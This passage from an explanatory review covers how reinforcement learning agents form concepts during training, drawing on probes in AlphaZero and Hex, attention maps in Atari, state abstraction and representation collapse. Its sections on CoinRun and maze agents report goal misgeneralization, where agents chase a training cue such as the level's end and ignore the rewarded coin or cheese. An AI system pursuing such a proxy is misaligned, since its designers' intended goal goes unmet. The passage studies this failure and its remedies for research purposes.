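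Check remained hard for probes to detect on the 4 × 5 board, even though the agent drew almost every game, which is the result of perfect play. On the 6 × 6 board, check became detectable during training, but probes could detect material and mate threats from the start, probably because the larger network has shortcut connections that pass the input along. Asking when the agent learned those two concepts therefore makes little sense. The same problem arises with language models, which have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), linear probes for the strategic situation in a game scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

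### A burst of openings, and the human record

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed much faster than its estimate of piece values. For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all first moves roughly equal probability. White's most popular first move, 1. e4, then became established within about 10,000 steps. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies to it rose from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues found only slow refinement after that, over hundreds of thousands of steps. They think the network had to learn basic piece values first, because until then it could not recognise the advantage that a good opening leads to.

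Human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied over training. The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits if all 20 legal first moves are equally likely and 0 if everyone plays the same one. AlphaZero's entropy fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero starts by trying every move, whereas the early human players in the archive nearly all began with 1. e4. Only 135 games survive from before 1800, so they may not represent the chess of the time.

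The details of AlphaZero's openings also depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, AlphaZero settled on one reply for Black in two of four training runs and on another in the other two, each with a probability above 85%. Kramnik sees no major theoretical difference between the two replies. The broad order of concepts was therefore more stable across runs than the particular moves.

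### In Hex, the search gets there first

AlphaZero's search could discover a useful pattern before the network represents it, or the network could represent the pattern first and guide the search. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) investigated this order in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, using Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They examined 21 checkpoints of an agent trained on a 9 × 9 board and tested nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can connect through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other.

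For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards for probing. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. They also built 100 boards per concept as behavioural tests, where the agent would win if it used the concept and lose otherwise. In a bridge test, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent must play in the other.

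With the search switched on, the agent began to pass these tests before the network's own policy did. Behaviour also began to improve before probe accuracy did. The paper concludes that the search seems to discover the concepts, and that the network then absorbs them as it learns to imitate the search. This makes sense, because a search can find a forced win by trying out moves even if the network hasn't learned the concept that explains why they work.

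The comparison between behaviour and probes is less secure. The authors counted a 5% rise over the starting value as the first improvement, but a 5% rise on a behavioural test does not represent the same amount of learning as a 5% rise on a probe. They also did not check whether changing the network's activity made the agent fail the tests, and they claim no causal link. The result may not extend to agents without a search, because they have no second system that could find the concept first.

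Hex also lacks the clear order seen in chess, as concepts of differing complexity developed in parallel. Even information about which cells are neighbours became readable at about the same time as the patterns that depend on it. The agent never came to apply some concepts consistently. At the end of training, it still filled useless cells in a quarter of the relevant tests. Such moves look clumsy to a person, but the agent isn't penalised for them if it wins anyway.

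### Where agents look

Researchers can track learning without probes by using saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) uses a method that passes the output's score back through the layers to the pixels, dividing it among units according to their contribution. Combining the pixel scores for each object gives a measure of how much "attention" the agent pays to that object, such as the ball or its own paddle.

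In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that brought no reward, and one that rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball. In all three, the agent's attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to its own paddle. Play improved at the same time as this last shift.

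The measure has some connection with behaviour. When forced to choose between two balls, agents mostly chose the one they had attended to more. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes chose it.

In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to destroy bricks, all four learning algorithms that Beylier and colleagues tested shifted attention to the ball and paddle before the score noticeably improved. Their strategies later diverged. Two of them returned about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while the other two returned about 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks then ruined the first pair's play but did little harm to the second pair's.

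Attention is weaker evidence of a concept than a successful probe. It can show that the paddle's pixels matter, but not whether the network has extracted the paddle's position, its speed or only its brightness. Saliency methods can also disagree, although the main results for Breakout held up with three alternative methods. The order of attention in Pong is best read as the order in which objects began to influence the agent.

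### Change without a named concept

Probes and attention profiles require researchers to decide what to look for. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) instead tracks a measure called causal emergence, which estimates how much better an observer could predict a layer's future activity from the whole layer than from its parts separately. For example, if one unit carries a signal mixed with noise and another carries only the noise, the second unit is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal. Causal emergence is the sum of two such gains from using the whole layer, one in predicting the parts and one in predicting the whole.

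The calculation starts from the correlation $\rho$ between one unit's activity and another's at the next time step. If the activity follows a normal distribution, the information that one provides about the other is:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.8 gives about 0.51 units of information, and a correlation of 0 gives none. Checking every possible grouping of the layer's 64 units would take far too long, so the researchers split the layer into two groups, averaged the activity within each, and compared the two averages with the whole.

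They trained agents on six tasks, with two learning algorithms and two network designs for each, and checked whether causal emergence changed in step with reward. To do this, they summarised its course with features such as trend and spread, and placed these in a two-dimensional space. They then found the direction $\mathbf{w}$ in which reward increased. Global alignment is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the line from the starting point $\mathbf{e}_0$ to the end point $\mathbf{e}_T$:

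$$\text{global alignment} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{e}_T - \mathbf{e}_0\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_T - \mathbf{e}_0\rVert}$$

Local alignment is the average of the same cosine over the individual steps in between.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Global alignment | Local alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft close to a pad | 1.00 | 0.00 |
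| Pendulum | Hold a pole upright | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Walk on two legs in a flat, 2D world | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Control a four-legged body | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Walker2D | Control a two-legged body with seven parts | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| CrafterReward | Survive in a 2D game like Minecraft | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The authors infer that learning slowly reorganises the network, while the short-term changes are noisy or cancel out. The large numbers should be read with care, because in two dimensions even a randomly chosen direction has an average cosine of 0.64 if the sign is ignored. The global scores were significantly higher than those from random projections, but not significantly different from those of ordinary measures such as entropy. In CrafterReward, the change went almost directly against reward.

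Causal emergence in the first 20% of training also predicted the final reward better than any single ordinary measure in all six tasks. In four of them, all the ordinary measures combined predicted it better than causal emergence did. The authors claim only that causal emergence predicts reward, not that it causes it, because they only observed the agents. Finding a good strategy early might raise both causal emergence and the final reward, without one causing the other. To test for causation, they would have to change causal emergence deliberately and see whether learning changed too, which they name as future work.

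### Are the stages really sudden?

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence for sudden stages. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then took a definite route towards the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Its regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible, dropped sharply between these stages. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly, which rules out noisy testing as the cause of the sharp drops.

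Their explanation is a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealised learner that has seen $n$ episodes, a type of policy with regret $G$ and complexity $\lambda$ has the approximate cost

$$F_n = nG + \lambda \ln n$$

and the learner favours the type with the lowest cost. Suppose a simple policy has 0.1 more regret than a complex one, but its complexity is lower by 20. After 500 episodes, the extra regret costs 50 and the simplicity saves about 124, so the simple policy wins. After 5,000 episodes, the figures are 500 and about 170, and the complex policy wins. The changeover comes at about 1,460 episodes and can be abrupt. In the experiments, estimated complexity did rise as regret fell. But how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner remains an open question, and the grid is a very simple world.

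In larger tasks, widely spaced checkpoints can make any change look like a jump. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) compared snapshots ten million frames apart, which is too far to show whether a new strategy took over quickly or slowly. Pigozzi and Levin give an interval of 5,000 steps, but their total of 50,400 test episodes implies 21 checkpoints per run, or one every 50,000 steps. AlphaZero's checkpoints were much closer together relative to the length of training. The rise of the opening move 1. e4 was sudden on the scale of the whole run, taking only 1% of it, but was gradual enough to span ten checkpoints and about 41 million training examples.

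Pass-or-fail scores can have the same effect. Suppose a test requires four correct moves in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. The pass rate then rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues also counted how often the correct move scored at least one standard deviation above the average move. This count began to rise before the pass rate did, so something relevant was developing while the agent still failed. This problem affects the results on AlphaZero's opening moves less, because the researchers tracked probabilities. However, a probability can also rise in an S-shaped curve when the score behind it increases steadily.

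Researchers have not agreed on what $r^2$ a probe must reach for a concept to count as present, so when a concept appears depends on the threshold chosen. Averaging can also hide sudden jumps. If ten agents each make the same jump at a different time, their average rises smoothly. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) found that the attention of Atari agents gradually became more like that of human players, but averaging the comparison over many images could hide sudden changes in particular details.

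The test data also affect the results. McGrath and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same human positions, so changes in the scores came from the network. But an early network had learned mainly from random games and may respond unusually to expert positions. The labels for the Sokoban probes, by contrast, described what the agent would do next, so they changed as its play improved, and Bush and colleagues had to make new ones for every checkpoint.

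Self-play can also speed up a change that has already begun. As AlphaZero comes to favour an opening, it plays more training games with that opening and gets more practice in the resulting positions. McGrath and colleagues note that the burst would have started at a different time if they had changed how often they updated the network that generates the games. They also cut the size of the training updates tenfold at 100,000 steps, which may help explain why the probe for Stockfish's evaluation levelled off at 128,000 steps.

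## How does reward decide which situations are treated alike?

Checkpoints show when a concept appears, but not why the agent learns to group situations that way rather than another. In the corridor, an agent could group its 800 pictures by wallpaper, by square or by whether it has the key. Reward affects the errors in the network's value estimates, and those errors affect which grouping it learns.

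### How an error reaches the hidden layer

The network's value estimate is a weighted sum of the activity in its last hidden layer, $\langle \phi(s), \mathbf{W} \rangle$. If the estimate for a picture is too low by $\delta$, the change in hidden activity that reduces the error fastest is

$$\Delta\phi(s) = \eta\,\delta\,\mathbf{W}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the estimate is too high, $\delta$ is negative and the activity moves the opposite way.

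On square 3, the value is 0.9 with the key and about 0.59 without it, whatever the wallpaper. Suppose the network starts by giving both cases the same activity, (0.5, 0.25). With output weights of (1, 1), its estimate for both is 0.75, so the errors are +0.15 and −0.16. With a step size of 0.5, the activity moves to (0.575, 0.325) with the key and (0.42, 0.17) without it. The estimates are now 0.9 and 0.59, and the two cases have different representations.

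Because all 800 pictures share the earlier weights, a real network can't adjust each picture's activity separately. Changing those weights helps only if they respond to a feature that the underestimated pictures share and the overestimated ones lack. The key is such a feature, but striped wallpaper isn't. On square 3, the errors for striped pictures are +0.15 with the key and −0.16 without it, so their effects on any weight that responds only to stripes nearly cancel.

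Reducing the error doesn't require the network to keep or discard information about the wallpaper. If the key with stripes produces the activity (0.9, 0) and the key with dots produces (0, 0.9), both estimates are correct, so both errors are zero, and a probe could still read the wallpaper from this layer. Situations merge only as a side effect, for example because shared weights or too few units make separate representations hard to maintain.

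State values also don't reliably show which situations an agent should treat differently. On square 1 with the key, the value is 0.729 and the agent should go right. On square 2 without the key, the value is 0.656 and the agent should go left. These values are closer than those for squares 1 and 4 with the key, where the best action is the same. A network that estimates a value for each action gets a clearer signal, because going right is worth 0.729 on square 1 with the key and only 0.531 on square 2 without it.

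### When two situations count as the same

Researchers who study state abstraction, the theory of which situations an agent can safely merge, use several criteria for treating situations as the same. In the table, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $G$ is any group of situations.

| Standard | Condition for merging $s$ and $t$ | Groups in the corridor | What it discards |
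|---|---|---|---|
| Same best action | $\pi^*(s) = \pi^*(t)$ | 2 | How much each action is worth |
| Same action values | $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(t,a)$ for every $a$ | 8 | When the reward arrives, if the discounted total is the same |
| Same rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | $R(s,a) = R(t,a)$ and $P(G \mid s,a) = P(G \mid t,a)$ for every $a$ and $G$ | 8 | Details that never affect reward, such as wallpaper |

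The two groups under the first standard are "key" and "no key". An agent that distinguishes only these groups can play perfectly, but it can't learn correct values, because it must use one estimate for all four squares with the key. Grouping by action values avoids this problem, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) confirms that it preserves the optimal value function.

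Bisimulation is stricter still. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately has the same value as one that gives a reward of 1 a move later, but bisimulation keeps the two situations apart because their immediate rewards differ. *DeepMDP* (2019) notes that bisimilar situations always have the same optimal action values.

None of these groupings has to match a human concept. If the key and door swap places in half the episodes, the best-action groups become "go left" and "go right", and each contains pictures with and without the key. The stricter standards give 16 groups, none of which contains every situation where the agent holds the key. Two situations where the agent has the key and is next to the door fall into different groups if the door is on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is because "left" in one situation is compared only with "left"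 in the other, so situations that a person would immediately see as mirror images are treated as different.

The right grouping also depends on the task. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives the example of someone hailing a taxi, for whom the type of vehicle and whether it is free matter most. If the reward in the corridor depended on whether the wallpaper had stripes, the grouping would have to take the wallpaper into account too.

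Exact bisimulation is fragile. Changing one reward from 1 to 1.001 can split a group, an instability that *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives as the reason for replacing the yes-or-no relation with a distance. A common version of this bisimulation metric is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

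The first term compares immediate rewards. The second, the Wasserstein distance, compares the situations that follow. It is the smallest average distance between next situations over all ways of matching one set of outcomes with the other. Because $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, a program computes it by setting all distances to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

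In the corridor, each action has one certain result, so $W_d$ is the distance between the two next situations. At square 3, situations that differ only in wallpaper have a distance of 0, while those that differ only in whether the agent has the key have a distance of about 1.29. Two moves to the right open the door only if the agent has the key, which contributes 0.9. After those moves, the episode with the key is over, but the agent without the key could still go back for it and earn a reward, which adds 0.81 × 0.478, or about 0.39.

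The distance is at least as large as the difference between the optimal values, here 0.31. A small distance therefore guarantees similar values, but states a large distance apart can still have similar values. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) reports that the metric is intractable to compute in practice, especially in continuous spaces, so it is more useful as a standard than as a tool.

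### Selecting concepts that matter for decisions

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses the action-value standard to choose concepts for an agent. The concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as "is the paddle above the middle?". The agent answers them for each observation, then chooses an action based only on the answers. People usually pick the questions by hand, but the paper's method, Decision-Relevant Selection, chooses at most $k$ of them from a longer list.

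It starts with the largest difference in value that any action has between two situations:

$$D_{s,t} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(t,a)|$$

If a set of concepts gives the same answers in two situations, the agent can't tell them apart. The abstraction error $\epsilon$ is the largest $D$ among all such pairs. An optimisation program searches for concepts that merge only pairs with a small $D$. In the experiments, the concepts also had to separate at least 75% of the pairs that called for different actions.

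The guarantee is that the best policy using the chosen concepts loses at most this much value compared with the best policy overall:

$$V^*(s) - V_{\text{concepts}}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is very loose in the corridor. If "holding the key" is the only concept, the largest difference within a group is between squares 1 and 4 with the key, where going right is worth 0.729 and 1 respectively. That makes $\epsilon$ about 0.271 and the bound about 54, even though this concept alone is enough for perfect play. No policy can earn more than 1, so the bound is informative here only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

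The experiments are better evidence for the method. Raman and colleagues had the method choose a quarter of the available concepts in five tasks and compared it with three simpler selection rules. When the agents received correct answers to the yes-or-no questions, the method beat the best of these rules by 159% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a door) and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When networks answered the questions, sometimes wrongly, the method matched or came close to the best rule in all four tasks tested, including Pong.

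The proof that the method finds the concepts with the lowest error doesn't directly apply to these results, because it sets the 75% requirement to zero and includes an ordering rule that the experiments relaxed. The method also needs a list of human concepts and estimates of action values as inputs. It can identify concepts that would serve an agent well, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network forms them.

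### The coin at the end of the level

All these standards assume that the situations in training are the ones that matter. If a cue accompanies reward in every training episode, an agent that tracks the cue gets the same rewards as one that tracks the cause of the reward, so the errors don't push learning towards either.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided what became the standard demonstration. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored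 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but seems to pursue something other than the reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The coin had some influence on the agents. Even those that had only seen it at the end of a level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

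Two other tests compared what the agent's value output (the critic) and policy output (the actor) had learned. Both outputs used the same image-processing layers. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and an actor that followed this estimate should have stayed there. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

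An agent's own behaviour can also make a cue misleading. Once an agent in the corridor always takes the shortest route, it reaches square 4 only with the key. It could then learn "on square 4, go right" and stop checking for the key there. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. By following certain paths, an agent creates correlations that fail when something moves it off those paths. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the resulting shortcuts habits, but they need not be habits in the sense of behaviour that persists after its outcome loses value. They are closer to faulty concepts, since they merge two situations that the agent should distinguish.

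### What has to vary

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent trained on an earlier version of CoinRun. They found features in the middle of its network that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the weights to make the agent blind to the buzzsaw feature, it failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The agent still avoided many buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

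Hilton and colleagues suspected that these features arose because the game generated a new arrangement of objects in every level. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level of abstraction. To test it, they trained two agents for each number of game levels, and two researchers rated whether eight features of each agent made sense. The table gives averages over the agents and raters.

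| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent seems to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasted. It completed over 99% of those levels, so learning anything more general would have earned it little extra reward.

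The ratings are weak evidence. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess from the graphs how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues themselves called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The later CoinRun result shows why the total amount of variety isn't enough. Langosco and colleagues also used 100,000 levels, but they varied only the layout and always put the coin at the end. The agents learned to handle new layouts but didn't learn to look for the coin. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. As this region grew, the agents did better with cheese placed anywhere, but they still relied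 on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measures how often training must include levels where following the cue doesn't lead to the goal. Suppose cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels, and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, because it can fail only in the remaining 1%. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce this agent, but the paper's theorem doesn't predict how often it will.

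In practice, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels failed unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the cheese from the corner. In a second maze, where the cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. In a third task, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Agents trained with many chests and few keys kept collecting useless keys when keys were plentiful. Preventing this required about 10% of training levels to break that pattern.

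To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program picks these levels more often. When such levels made up 1% of the original mix, all the regret-based methods they tested worked in the corner maze. The most flexible method, given exact regret values, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was informative.

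Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every level, and such programs are rarely available. With estimated regret, the same flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. Selecting levels also can't help if no training level separates the cue from the goal, unless the program can create one that does.

An agent may rely on a cue for a while even if training eventually corrects this, as Elliott and colleagues' mouse did with the corner.

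### A wrong goal or a wrong category?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent's mistake as a wrong goal. The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin but learned to go to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also describe it this way, but suggest that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. In that case, the mistake would come from the agent's category "coin", which would cover only coins beside the end wall.

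Work on concept extrapolation is closer to the second view. It aims to extend an agent's learned features and concepts to new environments, and *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, treats goal misgeneralization as one of the problems this could solve. *Alignment can improve generalisation* describes an algorithm that explores levels where the coin is in a different place but receives no reward information from them. It uses these levels to separate two interpretations of its earlier rewards, "go right" and "get the coin". The extra levels can reveal both interpretations, but the earlier rewards fit both equally well, so choosing between them requires something else.

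The difference matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing more competently. If the agent instead failed to recognise coins in unfamiliar places, better recognition would help. The distinction isn't always clear, though. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when an agent proposes targets for itself, judging whether a target is reachable also depends on the agent's capabilities.

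Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent wants to reach the goal's old location or mistakes it for the goal, because the agent would take the same path either way. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, since it depends on whether the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of responses does. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. The definition also requires low reward without specifying how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

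More varied tests can still reveal a pattern in what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some learned one target, and others learned a second afterwards. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. They gave each object a score $u$ and modelled the choice as

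$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the other pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, though training had never required them to choose between these objects.

Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Which cue an agent adopts evidently depends on details of the task and the network. It also depends on the order of training. Brown and Young's agents still valued the first target's features after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

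These results suggest that a wrong goal and a wrong category may not be sharply distinct. If value attaches to features such as "cross" and "red", the agent treats an object as a target to the extent that it has those features, so the same features determine both what the agent recognises and what it pursues. The actor and the critic also disagreed in CoinRun, which makes it doubtful that the agent had a single goal.

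A more direct test is possible for the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed that the coin hardly affected the critic's estimate, but not whether the hidden layers represented it. Researchers could train a probe to detect coins at the end of levels, then try it on coins in the middle. If that probe failed, and a new probe trained on images of coins in the middle failed too, the network would not be representing the coin there in a readable form. If either probe succeeded, but strengthening the activity it detected didn't make the agent turn towards the coin, the agent would be representing the coin without using it to choose where to go.

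## What happens to representations when reward is rare?

Reward shapes an agent's groupings through the errors in its value estimates, and an agent that has never received reward has no errors that could teach it to distinguish "key" from "no key". In the corridor, a value table that starts at 0 stays at 0 until the agent first succeeds. A neural network starts with random weights, so its first estimates are not exactly zero. But without reward, each target is just the discounted estimate for the next picture, and the only estimates consistent with those targets are zero for all 800 pictures.

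On the way there, the hidden activity can shrink. In the earlier example of square 3, the cases with and without the key both started with the activity (0.5, 0.25), output weights of (1, 1) and an estimate of 0.75, and reward made their activities differ. Without reward, if the neighbouring squares also have an estimate of 0.75, both targets are 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and both errors are −0.075. With a step size of 0.5, both activities move to (0.4625, 0.2125). If this continues, both activities keep shrinking and stay identical. In the extreme case, called representation collapse, all the features shrink towards zero.

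### What the learning equations predict

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed this process with simplified learning equations. They began with an agent that keeps a table of values and follows a fixed policy. If updates are tiny and every situation gets equal attention, the table changes smoothly:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma P V - V$$

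Here $V$ lists the estimates, $R$ lists the average rewards, and $P$ gives the probability of moving from each situation to each other one. The right-hand side is the average temporal-difference error. The solution is

$$V_t = V^{\pi} + e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^{\pi})$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the true value of each situation under the policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without reward $V^{\pi}$ is zero, so only the fading remains of the starting estimates $V_0$ are left.

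These remains don't fade evenly. An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values that one average step merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each such pattern shrinks by the factor $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$, so patterns with high eigenvalues last longest. For an agent that wanders at random through the five-square corridor, with the key and door removed and $\gamma = 0.9$, four of the five patterns are:

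| Pattern | Values on squares 1 to 5 | Eigenvalue | Share left at $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Slope from one end to the other | 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95 | 0.81 | 6.6% |
| High at the ends, low in the middle | 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07% |
| Alternating | 0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81, 0.31 | −0.81 | under 0.00001% |

By then, the estimates amount to little more than a constant and a gentle slope. On the slope, neighbouring squares have similar values and distant squares have different ones, so the agent has picked up something of the corridor's layout without any reward. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the complete return in place of the next estimate, doesn't have this effect because it shrinks every pattern at the same rate. (Lyle and Rowland's proof assumes that no two eigenvalues have the same size when their signs are ignored. The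 corridor breaks this assumption, but its patterns still fade at different rates.)

A deep network has to learn its features and its output weights together. If $\Phi$ has one row of features for each situation and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the output weights, the equations become

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P\Phi\mathbf{w} - \Phi\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \beta\,\Phi^{\top}(R + \gamma P\Phi\mathbf{w} - \Phi\mathbf{w})$$

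with learning rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without reward, the product $\Phi\mathbf{w}$ tends to shrink to zero, but either factor can do the shrinking. Imagine a single situation that always leads back to itself, with one feature, one weight and equal learning rates. If the feature starts at 2 and the weight at 1, the weight falls to zero and the feature settles at about 1.73. If they start the other way round, the feature vanishes. Because the update to the features is multiplied by the weights, weights near zero also leave the features almost frozen. An agent without reward could therefore end up with features that have collapsed, or with features that have barely changed since the start of training.

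To get a definite answer, Lyle and Rowland gave the network a huge number of outputs. All of them predict the same value, but each has its own random weights, which stay fixed. Since the weights can't shrink, the features have to. With infinitely many outputs, suitable scaling and no reward, the equation for the features reduces to

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

so each feature behaves like the value table above. If there are $K$ features, they come to line up with the $K$ slowest-fading patterns while their size goes to zero. The network still holds information about the layout, but in differences so small that it would need enormous output weights to turn them into useful values when the first reward arrived.

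This idealised model ignores random sampling and the fact that agents visit some situations more than others. It also lets each situation's features change independently, whereas in a real network all the situations share weights. Lyle and Rowland simulated a small world of four connected rooms, with no reward and ten features. With many outputs and fixed weights, the features approached smooth patterns, as predicted. When the weights were also trained, the features first resembled a smooth pattern but later turned into the most jagged one. With a single output, as in an ordinary agent, the features changed little. Collapse is therefore a theoretical risk, but the simulations don't show that it happens to every agent that lacks reward.

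### Predicting random signals

When every target is zero, a researcher can add other targets with an auxiliary task, which gives the network something else to predict from the same hidden layers. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, distinguish two ways this might help. The network might learn the same representation it would have learned without the extra task, but faster, or it might learn a different and perhaps better one.

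Lyle and Rowland considered auxiliary tasks with random rewards. Each extra output learns the value of its own randomly drawn reward function, which has nothing to do with the game. Under the same idealised conditions as before, the features now approach

$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z$$

where $Z$ is a table of random numbers. In other words, each feature becomes a discounted sum of random signals along the agent's path, and it doesn't vanish. In the corridor, one random signal might be higher in pictures where the agent holds the key, in which case predicting it would give the network a reason to represent the key. Another might depend on stripes in the wallpaper. Random signals can keep distinctions alive, but they don't favour the distinctions that will matter for reward.

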